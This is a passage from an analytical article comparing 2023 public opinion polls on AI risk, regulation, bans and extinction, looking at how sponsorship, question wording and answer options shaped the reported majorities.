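| ONS | More benefits or more risks | 14% | 28% |
| Ipsos | More an opportunity or more a risk for UK society | 19% | 39% |
| YouGov | Optimistic or pessimistic about AI's impact | 16% | 35% |
| Savanta | Positive or negative impact on UK society and economy | 39% | 24% |

The ONS found less negativity than Ipsos, perhaps partly because of how it defined AI. Before asking, it told respondents that AI included online product recommendations, medical diagnostic tools and chatbots. Those examples would have led some people to think of everyday uses such as shopping rather than killer robots. The largest group, 43%, saw equal benefits and risks. The harms people expected in their own lives were also everyday ones, most often the use of their personal data without consent (72%) and difficulty telling whether news was fake (68%).

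Savanta's result is harder to explain, because it was the only poll to find more people positive than negative. Its mention of the economy doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Ipsos' respondents also leaned towards risk when asked about the economy (32% against 23%). Savanta's respondents don't look unusually expert either. Only 26% felt confident enough to explain AI to someone else, close to the 25% in the Ipsos survey who knew at least a fair amount about it. The people who answered may have differed in some way the polls didn't measure.

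Only Savanta asked about the AI safety summit itself. According to PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much*, 76% thought it important that Britain host the event and 15% did not. But only 18% wanted the government to emphasise risks more than opportunities, while 25% wanted more emphasis on opportunities and 46% wanted equal attention to both. The poll also found that 55% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

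Thirty-eight percent of respondents trusted the government to develop policies that would reduce the risks, and 51% did not. YouGov's figure that week was much lower, at 14%, but YouGov had asked whether governments could regulate AI effectively, a higher standard than trusting them to try.

### Nine countries

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which ran the government's tracker, also commissioned a one-off poll in nine countries. From 9 to 13 October, Deltapoll questioned between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

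| Statement or proposal | Lowest | Highest | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts should test powerful AI | 59% (Japan) | 76% (UK and Singapore) | 76% |
| A government-backed safety institute should evaluate powerful AI | 51% (Japan) | 65% (Italy) | 62% |
| The extinction statement | 40% (Germany) | 56% (South Korea) | – |

CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found that majorities in every country surveyed supported testing AI and creating an AI safety institute. The UK government had an interest in these answers because it was about to set up such an institute. The testing question was also easy to agree with, since it asked whether experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe". The differences between countries are harder to interpret than the overall support, because people in some countries are more likely to agree with survey statements in general.

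The extinction statement drew less agreement. South Korea's 56% was the highest of the nine countries, so American agreement was at most 56%, compared with 59% in Rethink Priorities' US poll in June. Disagreement was also lower, at no more than 13% in any country, compared with 26% in the June poll. So at least 31% in every country neither agreed nor disagreed, or did not know, about twice the share in June. A larger undecided group would lower both agreement and disagreement, even if nobody had become less worried about extinction.

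In six of the nine countries, including the UK and the US, the largest group saw more risks than benefits. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, more people saw benefits than risks. But in nearly all nine, over half were worried about cyberattacks using AI, AI helping to design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI.

### Looking for an effect of the summit

None of these British polls can show whether the summit changed opinion, because all of them were conducted before it. Ipsos finished its interviews on 20 September, the ONS on 1 October and Deltapoll on 13 October. YouGov ran its poll for the campaign group ControlAI on 18 and 19 October (*Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023). Savanta's figures were published before the summit began.

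The government published the third wave of its tracker, CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023), on 6 December, but the online interviews ran from 11 to 23 August, before the summit. A 17-country survey by Ipsos (2024) for Google included about 1,000 people in Britain. It ran from 19 October to 6 November, so it mixes answers from before, during and after the summit.

The following year, the research company Public First made UK adults choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries such as China take the lead. Responsible development was chosen by 43% and the frontier by 39%. Savanta had asked a loosely similar question before the summit, but it let people give opportunities and risks equal weight, and nearly half did, so the later poll is no substitute for polling from 2023.

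## Polls commissioned by campaign groups, and the effect of wording

Campaign groups paid for the polls that found some of the largest majorities for restricting AI in late 2023. The most active group in the United States was the AI Policy Institute, a think tank co-founded by Daniel Colson. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, the institute argued that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and said it would fill that role. It also planned to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

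A sponsor with those aims has an obvious interest in the results. But YouGov did the interviewing for the institute's first two polls, and the institute published topline results with its releases. Any slant would mostly have come from the questions the institute chose, how it worded them and which figures it put in the headlines, all of which outsiders can examine.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

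| Poll, 2023 | Sample | Margin (points) | Question | Result | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July | 1,001 voters, YouGov | 3.3 | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% support, 25% oppose | 26% |
| 2–6 September | 1,118 voters, YouGov | 3.2 | Should powerful AI models be open source? | 47% no, 23% yes | 30% |
| October | 1,132 registered voters, Lucid | 3.8 | Biden's executive order | 69% support, 15% oppose | 16% |
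| 29–30 November | 1,238 registered voters, online | 3.9 | Did the OpenAI crisis change the need for regulation? | 59% increased it, 13% reduced it | 28% |
| 13 December | 1,222 voters | 4.2 | Should the European Union pass its AI Act? | 48% yes, 13% no | 39% |

Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. The AI Policy Institute explained in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* that it had simplified its September question because few respondents would know what weights were. Respondents read brief arguments before answering. The toplines of a later poll, *AIPI Survey*, give the full text of the question as asked then, in which supporters say open models spread the power and benefits of AI widely and opponents say bad actors could use them to build biological weapons. The question presents both sides, but a biological weapon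 is much easier to picture than a fair distribution of benefits.

Another September question was more clearly loaded. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 46% wanted to focus on powerful unknown threats and 22% on "weaker known near term threats". In the later version, the near-term problems included misinformation and bias. Respondents who thought those were the more serious dangers would have had to choose an option that called them weak.

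The most widely reported September result was that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Sigal Samuel covered it for Vox under a title in which Americans say "a firm 'no thank you'", and Mind Matters relayed the story in *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"*. Another article, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, called the result "definitely unanimous", although 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.

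The AI Policy Institute's October poll looks less like an outlier when compared with an Ipsos poll that no campaign group sponsored. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reported that 64% of Republicans supported the executive order and that 75% of all voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. Ipsos found 76% support for the order's safety standards about a week after it was issued.

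After the OpenAI crisis, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the "leadership chaos" had changed the need for regulation. This wording invites respondents to connect a boardroom dispute with public policy, even though OpenAI's board had never cited safety. The answers also can't show that opinion changed, because people may say an event strengthened a view they already held. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was no higher in November than in April. The same AI Policy Institute poll described effective accelerationists as wanting to do everything possible to speed up AI, then asked respondents for their view of the group. The responses, 13% favourable and 65% unfavourable, were mostly a reaction to that description.

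In December the AI Policy Institute reported support for the EU's AI Act "by nearly a 4:1 margin". Just under half of respondents supported the Act. The ratio is correct, but it leaves out the 39% who neither supported nor opposed it. Support was 64% for similar rules in the United States, described in the question as putting safety before speed.

Ratios of support to opposition are a poor way to compare polls because they depend heavily on how many people can say they are unsure. In July the institute found 56% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% against, a ratio of four to one. Monmouth had found almost the same support in January, 55%, but 41% were against. The difference was that 30% of the institute's sample were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, while nearly everyone in Monmouth's telephone poll gave an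 answer.

### The July headlines

The institute announced in its launch release that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, that figure combines the 24% who were extremely concerned about such a threat, the 19% who were very concerned and the 33% who were somewhat concerned. The first two groups total 43%. Another 18% were not at all concerned. Voters were asked how concerned they were, but the institute reported their answers as belief that the threat was possible.

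The answer scale in the institute's poll probably raised the total. According to AI Impacts, the scale offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people with none. Monmouth had offered "not too worried", which 28% chose. Without a similar option, mildly uneasy voters in the institute's poll may well have chosen "somewhat concerned".

The 86% who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe is also a sum, of 28% who called this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Here the top two answers do make a majority, at 53%. But the opening of the same release gives the total as 83%, a figure the AI Policy Institute later used on its home page. Rounding can't explain the difference, because rounding three figures can change their sum by at most 1.5 points.

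The claim that voters preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up by 72% to 8% seems to be a plainer mistake. The release appears to have taken one number from each of two questions listed by AI Impacts. In one, 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to quicken it. In the other, which followed brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The institute's home page now gives 82% to 8%, but others had already repeated the original figures. They included *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a Sentience Institute article on polling. The Sentience Institute is a non-profit that studies attitudes to the moral standing of AI and other beings.

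The institute also found 62% concerned about AI and 21% excited, while Pew found 52% and 10% a few weeks later. The different middle options probably explain much of the gap. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 36% did. The institute let them say they were neutral, which doesn't describe someone with strong hopes and strong fears, and only 16% chose that option in July. Its later toplines word the option as "totally neutral". When the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked again in January 2025, 50% were concerned, 25% excited and 25% neutral.

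### How many people wanted AI to slow down

In nearly every poll on the pace of AI, more people wanted it slower than faster. Whether those who wanted it slower were a majority depended largely on the other answers offered. The first, third and fourth rows below come from AI Impacts' list.

| Poll | Choice | Slower | Faster | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow, accelerate or keep around the same pace | 33% | 11% | 39% |
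| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Development is too fast, too slow or fine | 49% | 2.5% | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow down, or develop and deploy more quickly | 72% | 12% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | "Go slowly and deliberately" or speed up | 82% | 8% | – |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down or speed up, with a middle position | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slowly and right first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77% | 23% | – |

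None of the polls that offered a middle position found a majority for slowing down. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* also gave a reason for each side, prosperity for speed and safety for delay. The high figures come from questions with no middle position and from wording that makes slowness sound sensible, such as the favorable word "deliberately". The forced choice in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) linked speed with mistakes and caution with delayed breakthroughs. It produced a majority as large as the institute's, though no campaign group commissioned it.

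The *AIPI Survey* shows the same effect within a single sample of 1,053 people. When offered only "faster" and "slower", 83% chose slower, but only 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 33% disagreed. So at least 33% of the sample preferred slower progress without endorsing a significant slowdown.

Arguments in a question may matter less than the answer options. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave each of 1,000 citizens one of three versions of its question on a six-month pause. With no arguments in the question, 57% were in favour and 22% against. When it quoted the pause letter's fears, 61% were in favour and 19% against, and when it also quoted critics of the letter, the figures were 60% and 20%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That may be right, but with about 333 people per version, the margin of error on a difference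 between versions is more than 7 points, so the test could only have detected a large effect.

When YouGov's question included the letter's fears, support was 69% in the large poll on 3 April and 61% about a week later. The wording was identical, so the drop must have come from something else, such as the questions asked beforehand, the restriction to citizens or a week of criticism of the letter. Rethink Priorities attributed its own lower figure of 51% to a more neutral question, but support was still 60% with YouGov's balanced version. Differences between the people who answered may have mattered as much as the wording.

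The Sentience Institute tested whether people tend to agree with a statement whichever way it is worded. In its 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI, but when the institute asked about opposition instead, 37% were opposed. Those figures add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with whichever statement they saw. The effect isn't big enough to remove the majority, because counting everyone who was not opposed as a supporter still gives 63% support.

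### Bans

ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a YouGov poll that ran on 18 and 19 October 2023. Of those polled, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, 78% supported a global watchdog, and 57% supported slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, which 24% opposed. The release did not give a sample size.

ControlAI was struck that 74% favoured making companies register large training runs, and that only 18% said they did not know, even though the subject is technical. But in the same month, Savanta found that only 26% of Britons felt able to explain AI to someone else. Many of the 74% were probably responding to the general idea that companies should have to report to the authorities.

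ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) again reported 60% support, from 2,344 adults whom YouGov questioned on 16 and 17 January 2025. The proposal was now to prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans, and the summary mentions no treaty, so the matching figures aren't evidence that opinion held steady.

The American figures were close to these. The AI Policy Institute found 63% support for preventing superintelligence, and the Sentience Institute found 63% support for banning AI smarter than humans. Support was far lower for a ban on all new AI research. In March 2023, 24% thought this was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one, according to AI Impacts' record of a Public First poll.

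These questions offered no policy other than a ban, so respondents may have backed one simply because they wanted something done. The AI Policy Institute tested this in June 2026 by asking 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards instead of one without AI-specific rules. Across eight wordings, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and the institute acknowledged that the size of the majority "depends on the question". Its 2023 releases contained no such warning. The result on the temporary ban doesn't carry over exactly to 2023, since a ban on anything stronger than today's systems goes further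 than a ban on superintelligence.

### The extinction statement and the chance of extinction

Three pollsters put the extinction statement to Americans in the summer of 2023 and got different levels of agreement.

| Poll | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June, 2,000 adults | 55% | 18% |
| Rethink Priorities, June, 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, July, 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% |

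The institute's figure is 15 points above YouGov's, a gap well beyond sampling error. YouGov conducted both polls, so the panel is unlikely to be the cause. The institute polled voters instead of all adults, but voters would have to differ enormously from non-voters to explain the whole gap. Its poll also asked about hacking, weapons, and whether AI would make people dumber or undermine meaning in their lives. If those questions came before the statement, they could have made respondents more anxious. The American result in Deltapoll's October survey was at most 56%, which suggests that 70% was the outlier.

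Someone can also agree with the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, because they may still want governments to guard against it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up by Rethink Priorities, reports that the most common reason for rejecting the statement was that other problems mattered more. Only 23% of those who rejected it also rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

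Results varied far more widely among polls that asked for the probability of extinction. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reported on Public First's March poll of 2,052 adults, which asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. AI Impacts put the median answer at 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability by 2100, a slightly shorter period, and found a median of 15% and a mean of 26%.

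The answer format probably explains most of the difference between the two polls. Public First offered six options, and 1% was only the third-lowest, so people could see from the list that tiny numbers were reasonable answers. Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage, and people with little idea may then pick a round number well above zero. Its most common answer was around 1%, not far from Public First's, and 13% of people saw no chance. But a long tail of high answers pulled up the median and especially the mean.

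AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argued that people's real estimate must be much lower than 15%, since they ranked several other risks above AI. If nuclear war, climate change and pandemics each had a greater than 15% chance of ending humanity this century, survival would be in serious doubt. But this argument assumes that people's probabilities are consistent with one another, and they may not be. In YouGov's second April poll, 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. It seems safer to conclude that most people had no settled number in mind than to replace 15% with a smaller one.

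### Whether majorities give politicians a reason to act

The AI Policy Institute argued in its releases that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI because a strong majority of voters wanted it. That incentive would exist only if voters cared enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it, and in 2023 there was little sign that they did.

AI Impacts found that under 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. YouGov's respondents ranked AI fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by concern and seventh by likelihood. Public First's respondents ranked it sixth of seven dangers by worry and last as a threat to civilisation. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. In June, 68% told Rethink Priorities that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about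 AI's negative effects.

A politician who ignored a 72% majority on an issue of such low salience might therefore lose very few votes. Low salience also makes the majorities less secure. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Such opinions could change once companies and politicians start arguing in public.

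The institute partly conceded this, writing directly after its claim about incentives that AI was less salient than other issues because its effects had so far been moderate. This implied that salience would grow as AI affected more people, which was a reasonable forecast, but a 2023 poll could not establish it.

Polls not commissioned by campaign groups also found majorities for regulation. Ipsos found 77% support for security testing before release. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023), based on a September poll of 1,006 adults by the research company SSRS, found that 62% wanted the government to have its own AI experts even after hearing an argument against big government. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues found general support for regulation across the research, along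 with low to middling trust in companies and often in governments. They also warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Those differences matter little for the broad claim that most people wanted some regulation, but a great deal for the claim that 60% wanted a treaty or 82% wanted to go slowly.

In a January 2024 poll by the institute, 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were so large, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The question included a reason for regulation along with the candidate's position. It also had voters choose on AI alone, whereas real candidates differ on taxes, immigration and many other issues.
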